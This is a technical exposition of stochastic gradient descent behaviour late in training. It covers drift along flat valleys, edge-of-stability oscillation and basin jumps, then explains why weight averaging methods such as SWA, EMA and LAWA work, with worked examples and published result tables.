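Chaudhari and Soatto (2018) proposed that SGD in deep networks converges to limit cycles, closed loops that the weights trace repeatedly. They started from the observation that uneven gradient noise creates probability currents, but had no explicit formula for the currents.

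Kunin and colleagues derived a formula for the quadratic case and used it to reject the idea that the weights move in closed loops. The current along each eigenvector rotates at a frequency proportional to $\sqrt{\rho+\lambda}$, and the combined path closes only if the ratios between these frequencies are rational. Two rotations with periods of 20 and 71 steps return to their joint starting point after 1,420 steps, but rotations with periods of 20 and $20\sqrt{2}$ steps never do. Real data produce a wide range of unrelated curvatures, so the path should eventually cover a whole surface of constant modified loss. In a bowl, both kinds of path surround the same centre, so averaging the weights over many turns recovers it either way.

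### Drift along a valley of equal loss

Gradient noise can also move the weights steadily in one direction, even where the loss is level. The toy network with the valley $w_1w_2=1$ shows how. Suppose the input is 1 and the labels are noisy, so that each step uses a label of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Let $r$ be the output minus the label. A step of plain SGD subtracts $\eta r w_2$ from $w_1$ and $\eta r w_1$ from $w_2$. When we square the new weights and take the difference, the terms in $\eta r$ cancel:

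$$w_1'^2 - w_2'^2 = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,(w_1^2-w_2^2).$$

The imbalance between the two weights therefore shrinks whichever label comes up. Each kick pushes the network across the valley in one direction or the other, but also moves it slightly closer to $(1,1)$, the flattest point.

This drift is slow. Starting from $(2, 0.5)$ with a learning rate of 0.01, the network recovers from a kick across the valley in about 24 steps, while the imbalance takes about 40,000 steps to fall by a factor of $e$. After 100,000 steps, the weights are near $(1.08, 0.93)$, the largest curvature has dropped from 4.25 to about 2.02, and the average loss has changed by only about 1%. Halving the learning rate would double the recovery time but quadruple the drift time.

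Blanc and colleagues (2020) found that label noise makes a neural network's weights drift towards points where the outputs are less sensitive to the weights. Li, Wang and Arora (2022) derived a general equation for slow motion along a set of minima. This motion takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps.

The drift requires noise that persists on the valley floor. With clean labels and a perfect fit, $r$ is zero and the toy network stops. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* reports a similar dependence on label noise for networks that only multiply matrices. The stationary distribution along each learned feature shrinks to a single point without label noise, but is close to a Boltzmann distribution with it.

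Weight decay can produce the same drift without any noise, since $(1,1)$ is also the point on the hyperbola with the smallest weights. In the toy network, noise shrinks the imbalance by a fraction of about $0.25\eta^2$ per step, and weight decay shrinks it by about $2\eta\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.0001$, noise has the larger effect at a learning rate of 0.01, but at a learning rate of 0.0001 weight decay has eight times the effect of noise. So when a network drifts to a flatter place late in training, noise may not be the cause.

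We can check both versions against the step lengths. According to the formula in the previous section, the squared step length is proportional to the sum of the curvatures, so it would roughly halve between the start and end of the toy network's path. The ImageNet networks' step length stayed nearly constant for ten epochs, so any drift did little to flatten the loss in that time.

The weights can also drift in a direction that lowers the loss. Wen and colleagues (2024) describe language-model pretraining as motion through a river valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes gently down. If the loss is $5x^2 - 0.01y$, the gradient noise across the valley has variance 1, and the learning rate is 0.01, then bouncing between the sides adds about 0.0026 to the loss, while progress along the river lowers it by 0.001 every 1,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to 0.001 removes about nine-tenths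 of the added loss within a few hundred steps, but it also slows progress along the river tenfold. In this picture, a network can still be learning when its loss curve looks flat at a high learning rate.

### Weight decay and normalisation layers

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through them. The output depends on the direction of the weight vector just before such a layer, but not on its length. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) and Wan and colleagues studied how weight decay keeps the direction of these weights changing.

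The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, since changing the length alone does nothing. It also gets smaller as the vector gets longer. If its size is $G$ when the vector has length 1, it is $G/R$ at length $R$. Each step of plain SGD therefore adds $\eta^2G^2/R^2$ to the squared length, while weight decay removes about $2\eta\lambda R^2$. These balance when $R^4 = \eta G^2/(2\lambda)$, and the angle the vector turns through in one step is then

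$$\frac{\eta G}{R^2} = \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, the weights turn by about a quarter of a degree per step, no matter how small the gradient becomes.

This explains a constant speed for some weights, but it can't be the whole explanation. Kunin and colleagues found a constant speed across all the weights, including in VGG-16, which has no normalisation layers. The balance would also have formed slowly in their runs, taking roughly 2.5 million steps, or 500 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9.

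In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) removed the mechanism by training networks whose weights all precede normalisation layers and rescaling the weight vector to length 1 after each step. In many of these networks, the loss still levelled off while the weights kept moving.

Lobacheva and colleagues (2021) found that the balance can fail periodically. When gradients become very small, weight decay keeps shrinking the weight vector, so each step turns it further. Eventually the steps turn it too far and training destabilises. The large gradients that follow lengthen the vector again, and a new cycle begins. Averaging weights across such a breakdown would mix networks from before and after it.

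### Oscillation without gradient noise

Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained networks on full-batch gradients, which contain no noise, and the weights still oscillated. The largest curvature rose during training until it reached about $2/\eta$ and then hovered there, a state they named the edge of stability. At exactly that curvature, each step multiplies the displacement along the direction of largest curvature by $-1$, so the weights jump from one side of the valley to the other. The loss goes up and down over short periods but keeps falling over long ones.

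With momentum the limit becomes $2(1+\beta)/\eta$. At a momentum of 0.9, this is 38 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 38,000 for a learning rate of 0.0001. A network that was at the edge before its learning rate came down would be far below the new limit, at least until its curvature rose again. The edge of stability is therefore more likely to explain movement at a constant high learning rate than the movement in the ImageNet runs. Averaging also removes this kind of movement easily, since a displacement that changes sign at each step cancels over two steps.

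### Jumps between basins

Simsekli and colleagues (2019) argued that gradient noise is heavy-tailed, so a single large step can move the weights out of a basin. With Gaussian noise, escaping takes many small steps. In their heavy-tailed model, the time the weights spend in each basin is proportional to its width.

*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (Dudukalov, Logachov and colleagues, 2025) works out how long SGD can run before it leaves a basin. The proofs cover a single weight, in the limit of small steps. With finite-variance noise, the weight approaches the minimum of its basin if the number of steps is well above $1/\eta$ and well below $1/\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the chance of a noise term larger than $u$ falls only as $u^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the upper limit drops to about $1/\eta^\alpha$. Beyond that limit, the weight moves between minima.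 At a learning rate of 0.0001, $1/\eta^2$ is 100 million steps, but with $\alpha = 1.2$ the limit is only about 63,000, not much more than the number of steps in the ten ImageNet epochs. These scaling laws have unknown constants, so they can't be used to predict when a particular network would jump.

If the weights jumped, their distance from the start would rise suddenly. The ImageNet distances grew steadily enough for a power law to fit them. Jumps do occur in some of the small networks in *Almost Bayesian*, trained with small batches under conditions that produce grokking, a late and abrupt improvement on test data. Those jumps coincide with abrupt changes in accuracy, so the networks were still learning when they happened.

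Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested directly for moves between basins. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and at various points switched a copy to full-batch gradients. This removed the noise, so each copy settled at the bottom of the basin it was in. They then compared which test images each copy got wrong, so that two networks wouldn't count as different just because their neurons were in a different order.

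Copies from early in training often made different mistakes, and later copies ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. After a certain point, which Yang and colleagues call freezing, all the copies made nearly the same mistakes. In most settings, freezing happened no later than when the network first scored perfectly on the training set. Higher learning rates and smaller batches delayed it, even after allowing for the different step sizes.

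In this account, noise moves the network between valleys early in training but later can't. According to its noise model, this happens because gradient noise is weaker where the loss is flatter and the barriers between valleys grow during training. Checkpoints saved before the network freezes into one valley may lie on opposite sides of a barrier, which would make them poor candidates for weight averaging. However, the evidence comes from one small, easy task, and comparing mistakes can't detect drift along a single valley if the network's answers stay the same.

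### A settled distribution with moving weights

Zhang and colleagues argue that convergence should refer to the distribution of the iterates, which can stop changing even if the gradient doesn't reach zero. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 0.1, the full gradient lowers the loss by about 0.0053 per step on average, and overshooting and noise together raise it by the same amount.

This explains why the loss is steady but not where the weights are. If the settled distribution fills a round bowl, its mean would be a good network, but if it stretches along a curved valley such as the hyperbola, its mean might lie on the valley wall, where the loss is higher.

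Sadrtdinov and colleagues ask what determines the distribution. They propose that SGD at a fixed learning rate minimises a free energy, a quantity from thermodynamics,

$$F = U - TS,$$

where $U$ is the average training loss, $S$ is the entropy (a measure of how widely the weights spread) and $T$ is a temperature that rises with the learning rate. At zero temperature only the loss counts. At higher temperatures, the weights accept a higher loss in exchange for more room.

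In one experiment, a small and a large convolutional network were trained on CIFAR-10 for 1.6 million steps at many fixed learning rates. The small network could not fit all its training data. Its loss and entropy settled at levels that rose with the learning rate, except at the lowest rates, where they had not settled by the end of training. The large network behaved the same way at rates between 0.001 and 0.01. Below that, its loss and entropy kept falling and its estimated temperature approached zero.

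Whether SGD converges or keeps moving depends on the gradient noise at the minimum, which vanishes only if the network fits every example perfectly. Sadrtdinov and colleagues illustrate this on a sphere, where each training example has zero loss along one great circle. With two examples, the circles always meet, and SGD converges to a meeting point. With three, the circles generally have no common point, so SGD keeps moving.

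Even the large network may not have clearly converged. As it trained, its batch gradients shrank roughly as the 0.78 power of its full gradient, whereas a perfect fit requires the two to shrink at the same rate (an exponent of 1). The exponent was closer to 1 on smaller training sets. Large language models usually can't memorise their training data, so they belong with the networks whose weights keep moving.

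The free-energy test is weaker than it looks. Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose the temperature at each learning rate so that the free energy would be lowest there, so the only remaining test is whether temperature rises smoothly with learning rate. They also estimated entropy from windows of 1,000 points along the trajectory, and this estimate would stay the same if the whole cloud of iterates drifted slowly while keeping its shape. A steady entropy therefore shows that the spread of the weights is steady, but not that their centre is fixed.

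### Diffusion through a porous landscape, and along flat directions

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare late training to water seeping through soil, with the low-loss regions as the pores. The learning coefficient describes how quickly the volume of these regions shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum, and the spectral dimension describes how quickly SGD spreads through them. The squared distance grows as a power of time, and the exponent is the spectral dimension divided by the learning coefficient. To describe the slowdown, they replace the ordinary time derivative in the equation for the distribution with a fractional one, which makes the rate of change depend on earlier states as well as the current one.

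The fitted values imply exponents of 0.67, 0.63 and 0.98 for three small language models that had already finished training. For three image classifiers the exponents are below 0.01, so their distance from the start hardly grew. Power laws fit all six models well, but the spectral dimension comes from the same distance curve it is supposed to explain, so a good fit confirms the power law without being evidence for the pores. The runs were also short, at 1,000 steps for the language models and 2,000 for the classifiers, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Under plain SGD, only directions with curvature above about 100 would level off within 1,000 such steps.

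According to the theory, if the distance contains even a small drift term, one that grows in proportion to time, that term eventually dominates, and the weights have no stationary distribution unless something confines them. The theory's link between SGD and Bayesian inference requires a stationary distribution, so it depends on the absence of lasting drift.

Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, dispense with continuous time and treat each batch as having its own loss surface. The curvature then varies from batch to batch as well as the gradient. For one weight in a bowl of average curvature $h$, with gradient noise of variance $s^2$ at the minimum and curvature variance $\Gamma$, the stationary variance is

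$$V = \frac{\eta s^2}{h(2-\eta h) - \eta\Gamma}.$$

If the curvature varies enough, the denominator reaches zero and the weight has no stationary variance, even though the average loss is a bowl. With $h=1$ and $\eta=0.1$, this happens at $\Gamma=19$, compared with $\Gamma=20$ in the usual continuous model.

In nearly flat directions, the variance grows by about $\eta^2$ times the noise variance with each step. Ignashin and colleagues confirmed the split between confined and spreading directions in two tiny networks, with 386 and about 960 weights. In a language model with 6.6 million weights, they could follow only the twenty steepest directions they found. The spread in those directions levelled off as predicted, at a height proportional to the learning rate. These directions all had curvatures between 46.5 and 55.8, so the result provides little evidence about shallow directions. Even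 in the tiny networks, where the spread in a direction grew throughout the experiment, it might level off later, as in the lower rows of the table above.

Their theory also assumes that every batch is a fresh random draw. When Ignashin and colleagues instead trained the 386-weight network on the whole dataset before repeating any example, as ordinary training does, the spread fell sharply. This is probably because the gradient noise over a full pass adds up to zero if the weights barely move during it. In a flat direction, most of the random motion would then cancel by the end of each epoch. If the ImageNet runs used ordinary shuffling, this weakens the case that random diffusion along flat directions explains why distances kept growing over ten epochs, and strengthens the case for drift.

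### Which experiments would separate the accounts?

Two experiments would separate most of these accounts. One is to switch to full-batch gradients, as Yang and colleagues did. The other is to train many copies of the same checkpoint on different random batches and track their average position. Averaging cancels much of the random motion, which differs between copies, and leaves any drift they share.

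| Account | After a switch to full-batch gradients | Average position of many copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation in a fixed bowl | Motion dies out | Settles at the minimum |
| Noise-driven drift | Motion stops on the valley floor | Moves towards flatter points |
| Drift from weight decay or a downhill river | Motion continues | Moves along the valley |
| Edge of stability | Oscillation continues | Flips sides in the steepest direction |
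| Heavy-tailed jumps | Jumps stop | Hides a split into separate groups |

Averaging 50 copies reduces the random part of the movement by a factor of about seven. Over 50,000 steps at the ImageNet settings, the random part would fall from at most 975 step lengths to at most 138, so a drift of 1,000 would be easy to detect. Ignashin and colleagues ran 50 copies of their larger language model, but for no more than 1,000 steps, and they measured the spread only along steep directions.

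The length of such a run matters because the average would move at first even in a fixed bowl. The starting checkpoint is off centre, so the copies would return together towards the minimum. In the shallowest directions, this return could take thousands of epochs and look like a drift in a short experiment. Unlike a steady drift, it would slow down as the copies approached the minimum.

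## How can an average of weights beat the weights it is made from?

Averaging iterates is older than deep learning. David Ruppert proposed it in a 1988 report on stochastic approximation, the statistical theory of finding a minimum from noisy measurements. Boris Polyak had the same idea independently, and in 1992 he and Anatoli Juditsky published the standard analysis. Their method is to take larger steps than usual, let the iterates fluctuate, and return their mean instead of the last one.

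This solved a practical problem with choosing the learning rate. Without averaging, the steps have to shrink for the iterates to settle. The classical schedule uses a learning rate of $a/k$ at step $k$ and works best when $a$ is one over the curvature, so no single value of $a$ is right for a loss with several curvatures. In the valley with curvatures 10 and 0.1, $a = 0.1$ suits the steep direction, but after a million steps the weights would still be about 87% of their original distance from the minimum along the shallow one. Setting $a = 10$ suits the shallow direction but leaves the variance in the steep one about fifty times higher than it needs to be.

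Averaging does not require knowing the curvatures. Dippon and Renz (1997), in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*, show this for related methods that estimate gradients from noisy values of the loss. Their weighted averages require no prior bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and in the long run they are as accurate as a Newton-type method that adapts its steps to the curvature.

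Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, summarises the main theorem. Suppose the loss has a unique minimum $\theta^*$ and the batch gradients are right on average. Then, for suitable step sizes, the error of the average of $n$ iterates approaches a Gaussian:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\bar\theta_n - \theta^*) \to \mathcal{N}\left(0,\; H^{-1} C H^{-1}\right),$$

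where $H$ is the Hessian at the minimum and $C$ is the covariance of the gradient noise. This covariance is the best that any method can achieve in the long run from the same number of noisy gradients.

### Averaging in a bowl with one weight

The learning rate does not appear in that formula, and a bowl with one weight shows why. Rearranged, the update rule is

$$w_{k+1} - w_k = -\eta h\, w_k - \eta\, \xi_k.$$

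Add this up over $n$ steps. On the left, everything cancels except the last weight minus the first. Dividing by $\eta h n$ and rearranging gives the average iterate:

$$\bar w = -\frac{\bar\xi}{h} + \frac{w_0 - w_n}{\eta h n},$$

where $\bar\xi$ is the mean of the $n$ noise terms. The noise contributes a variance of $s^2/(h^2 n)$, whatever the learning rate. A larger learning rate makes each iterate noisier, but it also makes the weight swing back across the minimum sooner, so the errors cancel faster.

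With $h = s = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a single iterate has a variance of about 0.053, while the mean of 1,000 iterates has a variance of about 0.001. This is a 53-fold reduction, the same as averaging 53 independent iterates would give. Averaging 1,000 iterates doesn't reduce the variance further because each one keeps nine-tenths of the previous one's displacement from the minimum.

The second term in the formula is the remaining effect of the starting point. If the weight starts 5 units from the minimum, this term adds about 0.05 to the average of 1,000 iterates, which is more than the typical error of 0.03 from noise. At a learning rate of 0.01, it would add 0.5. Large steps therefore reduce the starting point's effect on the average without making the average noisier. Leaving out the early iterates, which Lakshmanan calls tail averaging, also reduces this effect. After 100 steps at the larger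 rate, the original displacement has shrunk to about 0.0001, so an average that begins there is almost free of it.

Neighbouring iterates are so alike that most of them can be discarded. Averaging every tenth of the 1,000 iterates, instead of all of them, raises the variance by only about a tenth. Averaging every fiftieth uses just 20 almost independent checkpoints and gives a variance of 0.0027. This is why methods that save one checkpoint per epoch can still remove much of the noise.

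In a network with many weights, averaging removes the most noise along the steep directions, where noise raises the loss most. At the same learning rate, positions along a direction with curvature 0.001 stay correlated for about 10,000 steps, so an average of 1,000 iterates keeps 97% of the variance there. This does little harm, because a displacement along a shallow direction barely raises the loss.

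### What convexity contributes

A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. The loss at an average of several sets of weights is then never higher than the average of their losses. In the bowl above, the typical iterate's loss is 0.026 above the minimum, while the loss of the 1,000-iterate average is 0.0005 above it.

With a constant learning rate, the average of the weights reaches the exact minimum of a quadratic bowl, but not of every convex loss. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) explains why. Under the stationary distribution, the gradient averages to zero. In a quadratic bowl, the gradient is a linear function of the weights, so it is also zero at the average position, which is therefore the minimum. In a lopsided bowl, the gradient still averages to zero but may not be zero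 at the average position, so the average can miss the minimum.

The convex loss $e^w - w$ has its minimum at zero and rises faster on the right than on the left. With a learning rate of 0.1 and noise of variance 1, the weight spends more time on the left, and its average settles near $-0.026$. A typical iterate is much further away, about 0.23 from the minimum. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach, 2017) proves more generally that, for strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive value, the average's offset is proportional to the learning rate, while the swings of the iterates are proportional to its square root. The paper also shows how to remove most of the offset by training at learning rates $\eta$ and $2\eta$ and subtracting the second average from twice the first.

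A neural network's loss is not convex. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, averages along the run still converge to the mean of the stationary distribution. But that mean need not be a good network, as the toy network's curved valley showed. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that the classical guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks. They rely on earlier evidence that the loss is approximately convex over the region that SGD visits. This assumption fails when checkpoints come from separate basins.

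### The trade between noise and lag

So far the iterates have fluctuated around a fixed centre. Now let the centre of their distribution move by $v$ at each step. The newest iterate has an age of 0, the one before it an age of 1, and the oldest of $n$ iterates an age of $n-1$. An iterate of age $d$ comes from a distribution whose centre was $vd$ behind the present one, so the average of all $n$ lags by

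$$\frac{v\,(0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1))}{n} = \frac{v(n-1)}{2}.$$

A longer window reduces the noise and increases the lag. The table shows both for the same bowl with a drift of 0.0001 per step. The last column is the mean squared error, which is the noise variance plus the square of the lag.

| Iterates averaged | Noise variance | Lag | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0 | 0.053 |
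| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.005 | 0.0091 |
| 585 | 0.0017 | 0.029 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.050 | 0.0035 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The best window is about 585 steps, and 10,000 steps gives a worse result than no averaging at all, even though the drift in one step is over two thousand times smaller than the typical distance of an iterate from the centre. In general, the best window is close to

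$$n = \left(\frac{2s^2}{h^2v^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the drift is ten times slower, the best averaging window is about 4.6 times longer. An average can therefore cover more of the run late in training, when the network improves slowly.

*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split between lag and noise for any set of averaging weights. If $w_d$ is the share given to the checkpoint of age $d$, the lag is proportional to the mean age, $\sum d\,w_d$, and the remaining noise variance is proportional to $\sum w_d^2$. The noise formula assumes that the checkpoints' fluctuations are uncorrelated, which is reasonable only if the checkpoints are far enough apart. An equal-weight average of $M$ checkpoints has the lowest possible noise variance, $1/M$ of a single checkpoint's, and a mean age of $(M-1)/2$.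 Compared with equal weights, weights that decline linearly from the newest checkpoint to the oldest cut the lag by a third and raise the noise variance by about a third.

They also work out which averaging weights give the least noise for each amount of lag. Plotted against age, these always form a straight line, either flat or sloping down, and if the line reaches zero, anything older is left out of the average. The best slope depends on how fast the network is improving and how much harm the noise does, so no one set of averaging weights is best for every run.

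Another approach is to correct the average afterwards. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, treat averaging as estimating the position of a fixed minimum from one noisy run. At a constant learning rate, the last iterate never settles, so it is a poor estimate. The plain average eventually reaches the theoretical lower bound on error, but in a short run it stays too close to the start. Their correction adds a multiple of the net displacement from the start to the end of the run. In the one-weight bowl, the added term is $(w_n - w_0)/(\eta h n)$, which exactly cancels the second term in the formula for $\bar w$.

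The exact correction requires the curvature, which takes a lot of computation to measure in a large network, so the practical version uses a coefficient that shrinks on a preset schedule. In experiments on fine-tuning language models, it improved on both ordinary training and an uncorrected average. However, the derivation assumes that the minimum stays fixed. If the minimum drifts, the corrected average still estimates its average position during the run. *Training for the Model You Return* (2026) goes further and redesigns the optimiser on the assumption that people will use the averaged network.

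### Stochastic weight averaging, step by step

Polyak–Ruppert averaging was well known, but Izmailov and colleagues observed in 2018 that people did not typically train neural networks with it. Some kept a moving average of the weights while lowering the learning rate, but the average performed much like the final weights. The bowl model predicts this, because a low learning rate leaves little noise for averaging to remove. SWA keeps the learning rate high enough for the weights to keep moving.

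1. Train the network in the usual way, either to the end of its normal schedule or for about 75% of it. The weights at this point, $\hat w$, are the starting point of both the new phase of training and the average.
2. Continue with SGD at a constant learning rate, or at the sawtooth rate described earlier, which falls in a straight line and then jumps back up.
3. Save a checkpoint at the end of every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the lowest point of every cycle if it is a sawtooth.
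4. Add each checkpoint to a running mean. If the mean already contains $m$ networks, the update is

$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{m\,w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + w}{m+1}.$$

5. At the end, run the averaged network over the training data once to compute its batch-normalisation statistics.

SGD continues from its own latest weights, and the average is stored as a separate copy, so it doesn't affect training. The copy adds little to memory use because the activations (the values that a network computes for each input) take up far more space during training. Updating the average also takes little computation, since it requires only one weighted sum per epoch.

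The learning rate affects how good the checkpoints are and how far apart they lie. A sawtooth schedule gives each checkpoint time to settle at a low rate, so the individual networks are much better than those from a constant rate, though less spread out. In tests on a 164-layer ResNet, higher constant rates generally made the average improve faster. Izmailov and colleagues usually got the best results from a rate between the highest and lowest values of the normal schedule. For their Wide ResNet, the normal schedule went from 0.1 to 0.001, and SWA used 0.01.

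Step 5 applies only to networks with batch normalisation. These networks shift and rescale the activations inside each layer to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. During training, the network computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch. After training, it uses values stored during training. The averaged network has never processed any training data, so it has no stored values, and those of the checkpoints may not match its activations.

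Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of two independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1. One checkpoint has weights $(1, 1)$ and another has $(1, -1)$, so the output has a standard deviation of 1.41 in both. With the averaged weights, $(1, 0)$, the standard deviation is 1. Dividing by the old value of 1.41 would make the output about 30% too small for the next layer. Noise in the weights adds to the variance of the activations, so an average that removes the noise tends to have smaller activations than any of its checkpoints. The extra pass measures the averaged network's activations without changing any weights. Networks that use layer normalisation, as most language models do, don't need this pass because they compute the statistics afresh for each input.

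Recomputing the statistics may matter less when the checkpoints are close together. Kaddour (2022), in *Stop Wasting My Time!*, averaged only the most recent checkpoints and found little difference when copying the statistics from the newest one instead.

### The 2018 results

Izmailov and colleagues measured training time in budgets, where one budget is the number of epochs after which conventional SGD stops improving a given network. The table gives their mean test accuracies over three runs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs sorted into 100 classes.

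| Data and network | Epochs in one budget | SGD | SWA, 1 budget | SWA, 1.5 budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 200 | 72.55% | 73.91% | 74.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 150 | 78.49% | 79.77% | 80.35% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 200 | 80.82% | 81.46% | 82.15% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-272 | 300 | 83.41% | – | 84.16% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 200 | 93.25% | 93.59% | 93.64% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 150 | 95.28% | 95.56% | 95.83% |
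| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | 200 | 96.18% | 96.45% | 96.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake-2x64d | 1,800 | 96.93% | – | 97.12% |

The one-budget column is the fairest comparison because both methods train for the same number of epochs. The gains in that column are 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. PyramidNet and Shake-Shake have no one-budget result because their SWA phase began only after a full budget of ordinary training.

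Three ImageNet networks that were already fully trained improved after ten more epochs of training with SWA, using a sawtooth learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.00001. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94% for ResNet-152 and from 77.65% to 78.44% for DenseNet-161. These gains are measured against the original networks, so they do not separate the effect of averaging from that of the ten extra epochs.

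Izmailov and colleagues showed clearly that an average of weights can beat the networks it is made from. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05 and averaged the weights from the end of every epoch from the 140th on. The individual networks stayed at about 65% accuracy, while the average reached 81.7%. For practical use, they still recommended starting from a conventionally trained network because the average then improves faster and more steadily.

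These results are from 2018 and are for image classifiers. Later gains over carefully tuned baselines have been smaller. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) found slight but consistent improvements in final performance across seven tasks.

### Moving averages that forget

SWA counts every checkpoint since averaging began equally, so its window keeps growing. This suits a network that has nearly stopped improving. Earlier in training, an average has to drop its oldest checkpoints or count them less.

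An exponential moving average (EMA) does this gradually. After each step, it moves a small fraction of the way towards the newest iterate:

$$\bar\theta_k = \beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_k.$$

Here $\beta$ is a number just below 1, unrelated to the momentum coefficient. An iterate that is $d$ steps old makes up a share $(1-\beta)\beta^d$ of the average. The mean age is $\beta/(1-\beta)$ steps, or 999 steps when $\beta = 0.999$. The method needs only one stored copy of the weights, whatever the value of $\beta$.

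Latest weight averaging (LAWA), which Kaddour introduced, forgets abruptly. It stores the last $k$ checkpoints, one from the end of each epoch, and gives them equal shares:

$$\theta_E^{\mathrm{LAWA}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=E-k+1}^{E}\theta_i.$$

Each new checkpoint replaces the oldest one. This requires storing $k$ copies, but they can stay on disk until someone needs the average.

The next table compares the shares that the three methods give to checkpoints of different ages. LAWA uses Kaddour's default of $k = 6$, and SWA has collected 20 checkpoints. The EMA also takes one checkpoint per epoch, with $\beta = 5/7$ so that its mean age matches LAWA's.

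| Age in epochs | LAWA | EMA | SWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 28.6% | 5% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 20.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 5.3% | 5% |
| 6 | 0 | 3.8% | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 19 | 0 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Mean age | 2.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Noise variance left | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/20 |

According to the formulas of Wang and colleagues, LAWA and the EMA leave exactly the same amount of noise when their mean ages match, provided that the checkpoints' noise is uncorrelated and the drift is steady. However, the EMA gives 13% of its weight to checkpoints that LAWA has dropped, which could hurt if the network was much worse at that stage. Kaddour found that exponential weights worked less well than equal ones for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, but this result covers only one setting of $\beta$ on one task.

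Kaddour's other results fit the trade-off between noise and lag. LAWA was fairly insensitive to $k$, but averaging more than 16 checkpoints made it worse, and larger values worked better towards the end of training than in the middle. In the earliest phase, when the weights were changing fastest, LAWA did worse than the unaveraged network. Ajroldi and colleagues likewise found that windows could be too short or too long, and that a window of about 1% of the run worked well across their tasks.

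### Iterates on a shell

In one dimension, an iterate often passes close to the minimum by chance, so it may seem that someone could simply pick a good one. With a million weights, this never happens. Suppose the iterates follow a Gaussian with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions. The squared distance from the centre is a sum of $d$ separate contributions that average $\sigma^2$ each, so the distance is close to

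$$\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

For a million weights, this distance is $1{,}000\,\sigma$, and it varies by only about $0.7\,\sigma$ from one iterate to the next. Almost every iterate therefore lies in a thin spherical shell around the minimum. The chance that an iterate lies within half that distance of the minimum is less than one in $10^{138{,}000}$.

The average lies inside the shell. Independent iterates are displaced from the centre in nearly perpendicular directions, so their displacements largely cancel when averaged. The mean of $m$ iterates lies $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ from the centre, which is $224\,\sigma$ for 20 checkpoints. In a quadratic bowl, the excess loss is proportional to the squared distance in each direction, so averaging 20 independent checkpoints removes 95% of it, and averaging two removes half.

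If the spread differs between directions, the shell becomes an ellipsoid, but the argument stays the same. Izmailov and colleagues used this picture to explain SWA, building on Mandt and colleagues' work on SGD's stationary distribution. They also plotted the loss and test error of a ResNet-164 on planes through three points on its training path. SGD's iterates lay around the edge of the region of good networks, and their average lay near the middle.

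Real checkpoints are less independent than they are in this picture. The weights move slowly along shallow directions, so successive checkpoints share much of the same displacement, and averaging doesn't remove the shared part. The picture also wrongly predicts that the averaged network will have a lower training loss than a network trained with a decaying learning rate. In the ResNet-164 experiment, conventional SGD ended with a slightly lower training loss than SWA, but SWA's test error was about 1.5 percentage points lower.

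## Why would the averaged network do better on new data?

Cancelling noise is enough to explain why an averaged network does better than its own checkpoints, but not why SWA does better than conventional training, which also removes noise, by lowering the learning rate. SWA's ResNet-164 had a higher training loss than the conventionally trained one but a lower test error, so the averaged weights must have some advantage that the training loss doesn't measure.

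He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, found the same pattern within single runs. They trained three networks with SWA on CIFAR-100, then continued from the averaged weights using SGD with a small learning rate.

| Network | Training accuracy, SWA | After more SGD | Test accuracy, SWA | After more SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 94.98% | 97.52% | 78.94% | 78.29% |
| ResNet-164 | 97.48% | 99.12% | 80.69% | 76.56% |
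| DenseNet-100 | 99.84% | 99.87% | 72.29% | 71.46% |

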